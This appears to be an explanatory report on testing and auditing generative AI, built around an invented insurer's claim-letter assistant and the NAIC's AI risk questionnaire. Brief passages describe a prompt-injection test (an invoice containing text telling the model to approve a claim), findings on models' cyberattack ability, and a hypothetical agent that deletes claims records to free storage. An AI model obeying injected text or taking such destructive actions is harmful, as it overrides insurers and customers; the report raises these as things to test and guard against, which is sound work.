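# Auditing and quality assurance for generative AI systems, and how they differ from conventional software testing

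## What software tests assume, and which assumptions a generative system breaks

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging whether it did what it should. It is one part of quality assurance, which covers everything an organisation does to keep defects out of a product, including writing down requirements, reviewing changes, testing, and monitoring the product in use. A control is a single check or procedure that prevents a faulty output or catches it before it does harm, such as a rule that a second person must approve large payments or a line of code that rejects a negative sum insured. Assurance is a reasoned conclusion, supported by evidence, that a system meets stated criteria. An audit is assurance from someone independent of the people who built the system.

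These practices developed around programs that people write line by line. A generative AI application is instead built around a model that writes text or takes actions. For text, this is usually a large language model, which has learned from a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. The application sends the model a prompt containing instructions and material for the task. Some of that material comes from retrieval, a search that finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The application may also offer the model tools, which are functions, such as a database lookup, that the model can request and the surrounding code runs. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these parts into three layers: a shell of ordinary code, an orchestration layer that assembles prompts and keeps track of the conversation, and the model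 at the core. Behaviour gets harder to predict, and testing more expensive, with each layer inwards.

### A premium and a letter

An insurer might use such an application on household claims. The assistant reads the claim, finds the customer's policy and drafts a letter telling the customer what the insurer will pay. A claims handler checks the draft and sends it. In an invented example, claim 1047, a pipe under a kitchen sink has burst. The customer asks for £2,800 for the ruined floor and cupboards and £400 for a new pipe, a total of £3,200. The policy covers water damage but not the repair of the pipe, and the customer bears the first £250 of any loss (the excess, or deductible), so the correct payment is £2,550.

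The same insurer has a program that calculates premiums, and testing that one is easy. Suppose the annual premium is 0.15% of the sum insured, less 15% for a customer with three years free of claims. On £200,000 that comes to £300 less £45. A unit test, which checks one small piece of a program by itself, looks like this:

```python
def test_premium():
    assert premium(sum_insured=200_000, claim_free_years=3) == 255.00
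```

If someone later breaks the discount, the test fails, and the failure points at the function. A developer can run it a thousand times a day for next to nothing. The letter invites the same treatment:

```python
def test_letter():
    assert draft_letter(claim_1047) == expected_letter
```

This test fails on almost every run because the wording changes. For example, the stored letter reads "We will pay you £2,550" and the new one reads "Your settlement comes to £2,550". The test fails in the same way when the draft matches the stored letter word for word but offers £2,950, the result of missing the exclusion. Loosening the comparison to tolerate small differences makes the test worse, because it would accept the wrong letter, which differs by a single digit, before the harmless one, which differs by several words.

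### What the premium test takes for granted

The figure 255.00 is a test oracle, which is whatever testers use to decide whether an output is correct. People usually assume that an oracle exists. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) uses the standard names, calling this belief the oracle assumption and the difficulty that arises without a usable oracle the oracle problem. The problem is acute for the letter, because many different letters would be acceptable answers to claim 1047, and people disagree about which ones. Judgements of quality often depend on the user's goals, the conventions of the field and the appetite for risk, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). In a claims department, the handler may want a short letter, while the lawyer may want every clause cited. Even for ordinary software, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based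 Software Testing* (2025) rejects the idea of one true oracle, because one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

Testers can still reach a verdict when nobody has written down the expected answer, and *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) classifies these verdicts by source. A crash or a hang signals a fault without any specification, but generating a fluent letter that offers £2,950 causes neither. A recording of earlier behaviour can serve as a regression oracle, which for the letter is the string comparison that has just failed. A trusted second implementation would settle the matter, but here that role falls to a claims handler.

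The premium function also takes only two numbers as input, each with a sensible range, so a tester tries the values at the edges and one from each group that the program should treat alike. Claims are written in prose, which can contain what Ma and colleagues list as typos, dialect, emotional language and unstated assumptions, and the boundaries between cases depend on meaning. If the customer adds that the pipe "had been dripping a bit since Christmas", it is unclear whether the claim is for a burst or a gradual leak, and many policies treat the two differently. Testers also cannot list every possible text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of twenty pieces. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many for any test suite.

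The premium can be tested against an approved rating table, but there may be little more to test the letter against than a wish that it be clear, fair and accurate. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, observe that developers often begin with only a vague idea of what to test, then revise the tests and the application together as they see the output. Getting every test to pass is often neither feasible nor the aim. Some teams skip this process altogether. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (2026), which draws on interviews with eight engineers, found mainly that people without a machine-learning background often shipped after trying the product by hand, then relied on usage figures and complaints. Eight interviews are thin evidence about an industry, but an insurer that worked this way would learn about errors in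 its letters from the policyholders who received them.

Defects are also harder to trace and fix in a generative system. When a premium test fails, the developer can trace the failure to a line of code. When a draft misses the exclusion, the search may have returned last year's policy wording, the code may have cut the document short, the prompt may be ambiguous, or the model may have had everything it needed and still produced a wrong sentence. Ma and colleagues describe how a formatting error in the shell can lead to a bad prompt and then a strange output, and they note that many systems keep no unified trace for following that chain back. If the model is at fault, the developer has no line of code to correct and usually rewords the prompt instead, which affects every letter the assistant drafts, including those that were fine before.

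Finally, the premium function doesn't change until its owner edits it. Most insurers would rent their generative model from a supplier. Suppliers update models often, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes that they sometimes do so "without explicit versioning". A test result from March may no longer apply in May, so testing of generative systems continues after release as monitoring.

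### Why the same claim can produce different letters

One more assumption sits inside the premium test: the function returns the same figure on every call. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

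$T$ is the temperature, which the developer can often set. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a simplified customer-service assistant with four possible next steps, each treated as a single token: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, the probability of a lookup is 64% and that of a denial is 2%. Raising the temperature to 2 brings these probabilities closer together, to 45% and 8%, while lowering it to 0.5 moves them further apart, to 87% and 0.1%. So at a temperature of 1, the same message from the same customer leads to a denial about one time in fifty, even when the software hasn't changed.

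As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest score. At a setting of zero, software generally takes that token every time, without a random draw. Developers therefore tend to expect identical outputs at zero, but the outputs often differ.

The reason is how servers do arithmetic. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects the result: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0, whereas 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1. For speed, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines on its graphics processors split their sums differently for different batch sizes. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this dependence on batch size as the main cause of variation at temperature zero,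 rather than the more common explanation that processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order. The rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one scores higher. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the text can differ too.

The same post reports an experiment with a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

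That repeatability slows the model down. In a separate trial on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, have since built the routines into it, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the remaining overhead at about 34%. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that other serving programs have begun to follow. An insurer that runs its own model can choose to accept the slower speed, but one that rents a model over the internet shares batches with other customers and depends on what the supplier offers. Some suppliers let customers fix the seed that drives the random draw, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that they may promise only best efforts, and a seed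 has no effect on rounding.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) lists regression suites among the tools that wrongly assume a prompt and a decoding setting fix the output. It also cites work that found variation in both the wording and the final extracted answer, the latter of which matters more to an insurer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can alter the responses. The effect is strongest in reasoning models because they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, over which an early rounding difference can grow.

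The claim assistant's output can also vary for more ordinary reasons outside the model call: the search may rank the policy documents differently after an index update, a database may hold a new claim, or the date may have changed. A small difference in generated text can lead to a large difference in what the system does. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that asks for records with status "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries are worded almost identically but return different customers.

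### A repeatable model would still need an oracle

Suppose the insurer runs its own model with the batch-proof routines, sets the temperature to zero and freezes the policy documents. The model now drafts the same letter for claim 1047 every time, with the same offer of, say, £2,950. A comparison with yesterday's letter passes, but this shows only that the letter hasn't changed. Hydari and Iqbal note that determinism is different from quality, and that a model which always takes the most likely token can produce repetitive text. Repeatability also covers only identical inputs. The next customer with a burst pipe will describe it in different words, and a thousand identical drafts for claim 1047 are no evidence about the letter she will get.

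Other kinds of software can have either difficulty without the other. Compilers and search engines can be perfectly repeatable and still lack a practical oracle for their complex outputs. The outputs of quantum programs vary from run to run by the laws of physics, but testers can often state how frequently each answer should appear. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) found that probability distributions were among the most common forms of specified output in that field, and that hypothesis tests were among the methods used to check them. Testers can manage variation when they know the right distribution, but nobody can write one down for claim letters.

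Repeatable runs do make diagnosis easier for an insurer. If a developer can reproduce a bad letter exactly, they can change the prompt, run the claim again and know that any difference comes from the change.

### Test cases for software that varies

Dobslaw and colleagues propose a four-facet taxonomy of test cases for applications built on language models. The *software under test* is a particular component with a particular model and configuration, so changing the model or temperature means testing a different system. The *goal* is what the test case is about, broken down into checkable properties. *Oracles* determine whether each property holds. *Inputs* include deliberate variations, some of which change only a text's form while others shift its meaning.

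The paper's example is a program that labels software issue reports as a bug, a feature request, invalid or a duplicate. One goal is a valid decision, with the properties that the output contains exactly one of the four permitted labels and nothing else. Another goal is consistency, which means the same report should get the same label on a second run and after a light paraphrase. As an illustration, the paper suggests testing with at least 50 reports of each kind, three harmless reformattings of every report, and, for a fifth of the reports, two rewordings that push towards a neighbouring label.

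The taxonomy's most useful distinction is between atomic and aggregated oracles. An atomic oracle judges one output from one run, as the premium test does. It may be a fixed check that always gives the same text the same verdict, or a check that can vary, such as a human opinion or a second language model acting as judge. An aggregated oracle applies an atomic one many times and combines the verdicts under a rule. The repetitions can cover several runs of the same claim, several versions of the wording or the model, or several judgements of the same letter. A strict rule fails the test on any violation, a threshold rule tolerates a stated share of failures, and a distributional rule measures how frequent and severe the failures are without requiring a pass or fail. The tester may also give some verdicts more weight than others.

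For compliance and safety properties Dobslaw and colleagues recommend the strict rule, and for softer ones such as politeness a majority or a threshold. Claim 1047 could then have a test like this one, in which the ten runs are only illustrative (how many a conclusion needs is a statistical question):

```python
def test_letter_1047():
    drafts = [draft_letter(claim_1047) for _ in range(10)]
    assert all(payment_in(d) == 2550.00 for d in drafts)   # strict
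    assert sum(is_courteous(d) for d in drafts) >= 9       # threshold
```

To show why one run is not enough, the researchers tested DroidAgent, an agent (an application in which the model chooses a series of actions) that operates Android apps. They asked it to create a flashcard deck named "Computer Science" ten times with each of two models. With GPT-4o, it succeeded nine times, in seven or eight actions each, and once opened a settings page and reached its limit of twenty actions without finishing. With the older GPT-3.5, it succeeded once. A single run would have given the wrong impression of either version about one time in ten. The choice of oracle also mattered, though the paper does not mention this. Its sample test requires fewer than twenty actions, so it would have failed the one successful GPT-3.5 run, which took exactly twenty. These results cover one task in one app with two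 models that are long out of date, so the success rates are no guide to current models.

Dobslaw and colleagues also examined six popular open-source testing tools: Opik, DeepEval, RAGAs, Promptfoo, Phoenix and Giskard. All six could apply fixed checks and model judges. None explicitly supported combining the results of repeated runs on the same input, or choosing how to combine them, so teams that wanted an aggregated oracle have had to write that part themselves.

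### How much of this is new to testers

Experienced testers may find all this familiar. Flaky tests, which can pass or fail with no change to the code, are an old problem, and teams have long tracked pass rates over many runs to deal with them. Dobslaw and colleagues acknowledge this, presenting aggregation as an existing habit that needs to become deliberate.

Conventional software can lack a test oracle too. A 2014 survey by Barr and colleagues, which *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) summarises, included a category for programs with no automated oracle. Testers of such programs use partial oracles. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names differential testing and metamorphic testing as the two most influential. Differential testing compares independent programs on the same input, and metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs when the correct value of each is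 unknown. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) describes metamorphic testing as a stand-in oracle for machine learning. It suits the claim letter well, because raising the excess by £100 should lower the payment by £100, whatever the wording. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts another conventional technique, regression testing, to agents whose runs differ. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) adapts methods for picking a useful subset of tests when running all of them would take too many resources.

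Conventional oracles are also less reliable than the premium example suggests. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system that an AI agent wrote and tested, and twelve of the defects were in the oracles. One test kept passing on a broken multiplication because it used the same wrong formula to write and read its data. Some checking commands printed a success message after an earlier step had failed.

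The best argument for conventional testing is that most of a generative AI application is ordinary code. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that on average about 22% of the lines in ten widely used open-source agents depend on a model's output. Ordinary tests can cover the rest, and much of the 22% as well, since a tester can feed that code a canned model reply and check what it does. But the projects' own tests exercised only 49% of all lines and 44% of the model-dependent ones, and they caught only a third of the small faults that the researchers planted in the model-dependent code. A new tool for generating tests then found 122 bugs, 69 of which developers had confirmed by the time the paper appeared. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects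 and found conventional tests in 87%. They consider those tests worthwhile because many agent failures still begin as ordinary bugs, such as a misread argument or a setting that the program fails to save. Only 5% of the projects had tests for prompt injection and similar attacks, in which text hidden in a document or web page redirects the model. Both samples consist of open-source agents, many of them coding tools, so results for an insurer's private systems may be better or worse.

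This is a strong case, and an assurance team should start with the ordinary code around the model, where testing takes little effort and the results are clear. The case is weaker for the letter itself. Each difficulty has a precedent, but the letter combines all of them in the part of the application that the customer reads. The borrowed techniques also check only part of what makes a letter correct. A draft that misses the exclusion offers £2,950, and when the excess is raised by £100 it offers £2,850. The metamorphic test passes because the offer falls by the right amount, even though both offers are wrong.

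### What carries over

Ma and colleagues divide testing methods into those that a team can keep, those it must translate, and those it has to bring in from fields such as language processing and AI safety. Applied loosely to the claim assistant, their division looks like this:

| Practice | Status | In the claim assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Carries over | Exact checks on payment arithmetic and form parsing |
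| Interface and integration tests | Carries over | The policy database times out, or the model's reply is malformed |
| Load tests | Carries over | Response times on the morning after a storm |
| Checks on the output | Adapt | Exact match for the amount, written criteria for the rest |
| Regression tests | Adapt | Compare rates of acceptable letters over repeated runs, in place of exact text |
| Coverage | Adapt | Count kinds of claim and ways of describing them, as well as lines of code |
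| Fault diagnosis | Adapt | Keep the retrieved documents, full prompt, raw reply and tool calls for each draft |
| Support for statements | New | Trace each statement in the letter to the policy or the claim file |
| Checks on a model judge | New | Measure how often the judge misses a bad letter or rejects a good one |
| Hidden instructions | New | Submit an invoice with text that tells the model to approve the claim |
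| Unannounced model changes | New | Rerun a fixed set of claims although the insurer has changed nothing |

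## Setting the scope: what insurance supervisors ask a company to show

Before anyone tests the claim assistant, the insurer has to list the AI systems it runs and decide which need the most attention. It also helps to know early what evidence a supervisor could ask for, because keeping records from the start is much easier than reconstructing them for an examiner. American regulators have written much of this down. Each US state supervises its own insurance market, and the state regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC cannot make law, but its members draft model texts that each state can choose to use.

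### The 2023 bulletin

On 4 December 2023 the NAIC's members unanimously adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. JD Supra's *States Continue to Develop Law and Guidance in This Area* lists validation, testing and retesting among the standards it sets for an insurer's AI programme. States then began to issue their own versions. JD Supra reports that Connecticut was the third state to adopt the text, after Alaska and New Hampshire, with its Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024). By July 2026, 25 or 26 states had adopted it, according to Connecticut's insurance commissioner, Joshua Hershman, on *Break Some Dishes* (2026), a podcast from the insurance technology company Zinnia.

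A bulletin is quicker to produce than a statute. In cyber security, Hershman says, New York passed a law around 2017, the NAIC spent two years turning it into a model act, and state legislatures needed two or three more years to pass it. But the AI bulletin is vague about the testing it expects, which is where testers most need detail. "It just says testing," Hershman says. He describes some insurers that want to use AI more widely but hold back because their lawyers can't tell them what the regulator expects, and others that take the risk.

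Connecticut also asks insurers based in the state to sign the Insurance Department's *Artificial Intelligence Certification*, in which they certify that they have reviewed the bulletin. An insurer can tick a box on the form to declare that it uses no AI systems of the kind the bulletin covers. It can only do so honestly if it has looked for such systems, including any that a department bought without telling the technology team.

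### A questionnaire for examiners

The NAIC's working group on big data and AI then wrote a set of questions that examiners can put to an insurer, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*. Version 5.0, which the group took up at the end of August 2026, has four parts. Exhibit A is a count of the company's AI systems, Exhibit B covers how the company governs them, Exhibit C covers individual high-risk models, and Exhibit D covers data. Regulators may start with Exhibit A and stop there if the company uses little AI or uses it only where the risk is low.

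Examiners can add the Supplement's exhibits to their existing examinations of insurers' finances and market conduct, meaning how insurers treat customers. According to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), the Supplement is not a product certification, a rating system or a new insurance law. An insurer that fills it in therefore can't advertise its claim assistant as approved. Regulators' power to demand answers comes from each state's existing examination laws. The NAIC tells regulators to cite those laws when they send the questions, along with any laws that keep the answers confidential.

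The NAIC also says it does not intend its questions about a company's AI programme to create new requirements. In practice, insurers may feel little difference between a question and a requirement. An insurer that answers "none" to a question about independent validation has broken no rule in the Supplement, but it has given its examiner a reason to look into validation next.

### Counting systems, and deciding what each one does

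Exhibit A is a table with thirteen rows, one for each area of the business, such as marketing, underwriting, claims and fraud. In each row the company enters the number of AI systems in use and the number it introduced recently. It also counts the AI models that directly affect consumers and those that have a material effect on its finances. It splits each of these two counts into generalised linear models, generative and agentic models, and all others. A generalised linear model is a statistical formula that estimates, for example, how a driver's age relates to the chance of an accident.

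Systems and models are different units. The claim assistant is one system, but it contains a language model and quite possibly a second learned model that ranks policy documents for the search. The premium calculator from the earlier example uses ordinary arithmetic and contains no model. But if the insurer's actuaries derived its 0.15% rate with a generalised linear model, that model belongs in the table. A company that already keeps an inventory of its AI systems can offer that inventory in place of Exhibit A.

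To fill in the consumer columns, the company has to decide what role each tool plays. The NAIC defines three:

- **Support:** the system provides information but doesn't suggest a decision.
- **Augmentation:** the system suggests an answer to, or advises, a person who makes the decision.
- **Automation:** the system works without human intervention.

Models that augment or automate decisions about consumers count as having direct consumer impact. The claim assistant belongs in this count because its draft for claim 1047 suggests an answer by proposing a payment. That makes it augmentation rather than support, even though a claims handler reads every letter and approves it. If the insurer later let the assistant send letters and release payments by itself, it would become automation.

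Some tools are harder to classify. Suppose the insurer has a second tool that only summarises the claim file for the handler. Under the definitions it counts as support, but a summary that leaves out the pipe exclusion could lead the handler to offer £2,950, just as a bad draft could. The NAIC's longer definition of direct consumer impact treats internal tools as less relevant if they do not "materially affect an outcome for a specific consumer", and a claims summary could well have such an effect. The cautious course is to list the summariser, explain the doubt and ask the regulator. The instructions to Exhibit A invite companies to send such questions in writing.

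Generative and agentic models share a single column, so a tool that drafts letters and an agent that pays claims each add one to the same count. An examiner can't tell from the count which the company has. That becomes clear only in later answers, where the company has to describe how each model is used and whether it automates, augments or supports.

The second half of Exhibit A asks for the inventory itself, with a description, an area of the business, a risk level and the likely consumer and financial effects for each model. With a few fields borrowed from Exhibit C, the entry for the claim assistant might look like this:

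| Field | Entry for the claim assistant |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Rented language model, with the supplier's version label; application version 2.3 |
| What the model does | Reads the claim and the policy, then drafts a letter with a proposed payment |
| Use case and area | Settling household claims; claims |
| Role | Augmentation |
| Consumer impact | Direct: a customer may receive the wrong amount or a wrong reason for refusal |
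| Financial impact | Below the company's materiality threshold |
| Inherent risk | High |
| Developer | A mix: supplier's model, insurer's own prompts, search and code |
| Last test | Date, claims used, and both version numbers on that date |

### Rating the risk

"Materiality" in the Supplement is the amount of money above which an error would change an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. The regulator can set this amount or accept the company's own figure with reasons. Suppose the insurer sends 20,000 claim letters a year and 2% of them overpay by £400 because the draft misses an exclusion. The 400 errors would cost £160,000, a very small sum for a large insurer. If the same number of letters underpaid by £400 instead, the company would save £160,000 and 400 customers would each be £400 short. The definition of direct consumer impact contains no sum of money, so the assistant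 stays in the consumer columns even though it drops out of the financial ones.

"Inherent risk" means the risk before any controls. The NAIC asks companies for this figure, so an insurer can't rate the claim assistant as low-risk on the grounds that a handler checks every draft. That check belongs in the residual risk, which is what remains after controls. Separating the two also shows the insurer how much depends on the handler. The NAIC's definition, taken from the handbook for financial examiners, covers economic loss and inaccurate financial reporting but doesn't mention harm to consumers. An insurer that applied it literally could give a low rating to a tool that regularly short-changed people, so the rating should cover harm to consumers as well.

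The Supplement leaves companies to choose their own criteria for high risk. One set of criteria comes from Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates the financial strength of insurers, who spoke to the working group on 13 August 2026. The minutes, in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), list five factors. He presented them for discussion, and they are not part of AM Best's rating method. Applied to the claim assistant, they come out roughly as follows:

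| Factor | The claim assistant |
|---|---|
| Importance of the decision | High: it proposes what a customer will receive |
| How much the system does alone | Limited: it searches and drafts, and a handler sends |
| Whether the company can explain a result | Partly: it can show the documents and prompt, but not why the model chose a sentence |
| How quickly the system can change | Fast: the supplier can replace the model overnight |
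| Dependence on a third party | Heavy: the insurer can test the model but cannot repair it |

Imsirovic gave no weights or formula. Averaging the five factors would be a mistake, because the assistant's limited autonomy would partly offset the payment's importance. It seems safer to let the importance of the decision set a minimum rating and use the other four to raise it.

Imsirovic placed some typical tools by their importance and autonomy. A research assistant for underwriters scores low on both. Tools that summarise claims for adjusters or extract data from medical records also only assist a person, but their output matters more, so the reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to reject it. This is a stricter view of claim summaries than the NAIC's "support" label suggests. An automated system that makes narrowly defined changes to policies has more autonomy, but the consequences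 are less serious. An agent that routes and pays claims combines high autonomy with serious consequences, and Imsirovic considers it the most demanding case.

Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, asked whether the company can undo the damage. If a chatbot gives a customer false information, a member of staff can correct it. His other example was an agent that permanently deletes the company's claims records to free up storage space, which the company might not recover from. One useful check for the claim assistant is whether its database tool can write as well as read. If the tool only needs to look up policies, removing its permission to change them lowers the inherent risk with almost no drawback.

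A change in permissions can also make a rating out of date. Imsirovic described a review by the Bank of England and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. It covered more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for AI agents over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%, and the number of servers that can execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. In separate tests, the institute found that models did 59% better on multi-step cyberattack scenarios when it raised their computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no retraining. So an insurer's system could become riskier without a change of model if someone gave it more attempts, better tools or access to the payment system. The inventory needs to record the whole application, including prompts, documents,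 memory and permissions, and the insurer should review the rating when any of these change.

### How the company governs its systems

Exhibit B has a narrative version and a checklist version. In the checklist, the company states, among other things, whether it has a written AI programme and who adopted it, then gives a document and page number for each of sixteen topics, from consumer complaints to supplier oversight. This is easy to complete if the policies exist, but a page reference proves only that someone wrote a policy.

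The NAIC asks for more in the narrative version. It asks who validates and tests the systems a company developed itself, and whether those people are independent of the developers. In a separate question, it asks about the testing of systems from suppliers but doesn't mention independence. Both questions apply to the claim assistant, because only the model comes from the supplier. An insurer that answered only the supplier question could leave out that the same three developers wrote the prompts and judged the letters.

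Supervisors also ask the company to explain where and why an AI system's development, testing and implementation differ from those for its established IT systems. For the claim assistant, the insurer would mainly report that it tests the letters against written criteria over repeated runs. It might also have to report that the AI team skipped change approval or code review because the project began as an experiment, which is probably not a good reason.

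For systems with direct consumer impact, regulators want to know whether a human is in the loop, whether volumes are high, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. Staff cuts matter because they can affect how much time each remaining handler has for each draft. In Exhibit B, regulators also ask how the company assesses autonomy and reversibility, the two features that separate the drafting assistant from Stolyarov's record-deleting agent.

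### Individual models and their data

Exhibit C has fifteen fields for each high-risk model. The company must describe how it validated the model before use and how it monitors performance afterwards. The suggested topics for testing are accuracy, unfair discrimination, unfair trade practices, declining performance and drift. The NAIC defines drift as the decay in a model's performance when the data it receives in use no longer resembles its training data. This definition suits a pricing model whose customers have changed over five years, but it is a poor fit for a supplier's overnight update, which can alter the claim letters while the claims themselves stay the same. An insurer should report both kinds of change.

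The insurer must also give the date of its last test. If it rents the model, it should also give the version it tested, because the supplier may have changed the model since. Exhibit C sets no pass mark. The insurer describes its testing, and the examiner decides whether to ask further questions. The insurer also chooses which models count as high-risk, but examiners can ask for the risk assessment and the full inventory and query any rating that looks too low. Without that check, letting insurers rate their own models would be a serious weakness.

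Other fields cover the model's limitations and any regulatory action over its use, including informal agreements and fines. A useful limitations entry for the claim assistant would be specific. For example, the insurer might write that it has tested the assistant on burst pipes and storm damage but not on subsidence, and that the software sends subsidence claims straight to a handler.

Exhibit D lists 25 types of data, such as aerial imagery, income, criminal convictions, voice analysis and ethnicity. The company states how a model uses each type and whether the data came from inside the company or from a named supplier. The form has its origins in predictive models, such as pricing formulas, where an actuary can list every variable. An insurer using a language model doesn't know what was in the training text, and the supplier may not disclose it. The insurer can list the material that its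 own application sends to the model, but this may include information nobody intended to use. For example, a claimant who explains that she was in hospital when the pipe burst has put medical information into the prompt.

### Proof that a control works

Imsirovic told the working group that examiners need to see more than policies, because two companies can have identical policies and very different governance in practice. He also considers a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change. For generative systems, he would look for signs that review becomes stricter when the output matters more and that the company retests after a supplier's update. For agents, he wants stronger evidence, including tested permissions, logs from which the company can reconstruct each action, and a way to stop the process and return to a safe state.

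The answer he hears most often to questions about governance is that there is a human in the loop, but he hears it mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation. A company with good human oversight should be able to produce a case in which someone challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. For the claim assistant, this could be as simple as a log entry with the model's draft for claim 1047, the handler's correction from £2,950 to £2,550, and the reason. Software can store all three automatically. If the log shows no corrections in six months, the assistant may be excellent or the handlers may have stopped reading the drafts, and the insurer needs separate tests to find out which.

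According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, regulators also want change histories and the ability to audit and explain an AI-generated outcome. The records that developers keep to trace a faulty draft will also help meet these demands if the insurer stores them long enough.

### The pilot and the industry's objections

John Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, for InsuranceNewsNet, that trade groups heavily criticised the questionnaire at the NAIC's December 2025 meeting and that ten insurance companies were due to take part in a trial. The trial began in March 2026 with twelve states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Their regulators met almost weekly. Some states used the exhibits in examinations they had already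 planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. States could change or add questions, so the twelve trials were not identical.

The staff's summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* suggests which complaints the regulators accepted. In response to comments about the scope of the document's use, version 5.0 clarifies that the existing handbooks determine which companies receive questions. Many companies in the pilot received several exhibits at once, so the new text includes an example of when a regulator should ask for less. The separate columns for each type of model also help examiners limit their requests. If a company uses only generalised linear models, the examiner may decide to go no further, although the NAIC warns that these models can discriminate unfairly too.

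Other changes give companies more to do. The request for a model inventory, only implied in earlier drafts, is explicit in version 5.0, which also has new questions about explainability, materiality and the oversight of suppliers' models. The staff also added a definition of agentic AI and removed one for "degree of potential harm to consumers". These changes improve the questions, but they don't measure how often insurers' AI systems make mistakes. Measuring that in the pilot wouldn't have been easy, because each state could ask different things.

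The working group planned a 30-day comment period for version 5.0 and a 14-day one for version 6.0, and scheduled version 7.0 for possible adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting in November 2026. An insurer preparing for an examination should ask its state which version, if any, the examiner will use. The core work will probably be the same whichever version applies, because any plausible final version would include an inventory and a risk rating.

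### Connecticut's proposal

The NAIC's pilot plan from early 2026 left states free to take other action on AI in the meantime (NAIC), and Connecticut, one of the twelve pilot states, has now proposed its own rules. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, reports that insurers would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions.

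Hershman's remarks in July suggest that he may want statistical tests of whether a model's results break existing laws. He pointed to a handful of laws with yes-or-no standards, such as whether an insurer handled a claim fairly or discriminated illegally in underwriting. In his view, an unusual pattern wouldn't prove a violation but would lead the regulator to ask for the business reason. For the household insurer, this might mean comparing payments to similar customers with similar losses. Reviewing letters one at a time can't replace that comparison, because each letter can be accurate, polite and well supported even when people who write less fluent English receive less.

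The requirement to halt unauthorised actions would matter more for agents than for a drafting tool. The claim assistant can already query the customer database, among other things that need limits, and ordinary code can block any query outside the current claim. An insurer that gives the assistant access to payments would need to be able to stop a payment in progress, find out what the assistant had already paid and keep settling claims without it. At the August meeting, Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared this to planning for the sudden disappearance of a key employee.

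Hershman encourages insurers to move fast on internal tools, including letter writing that involves no decision, and to take more care where AI approves or denies claims. The claim assistant is part of the claims decision if the model works out the payment. If the handler decides the payment first and the model only puts it into words, the assistant is close to a letter-writing tool, though it could still misstate the reason. Having the handler and ordinary code settle the amount before the model writes anything would lower the risk considerably.

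### Europe and the banks

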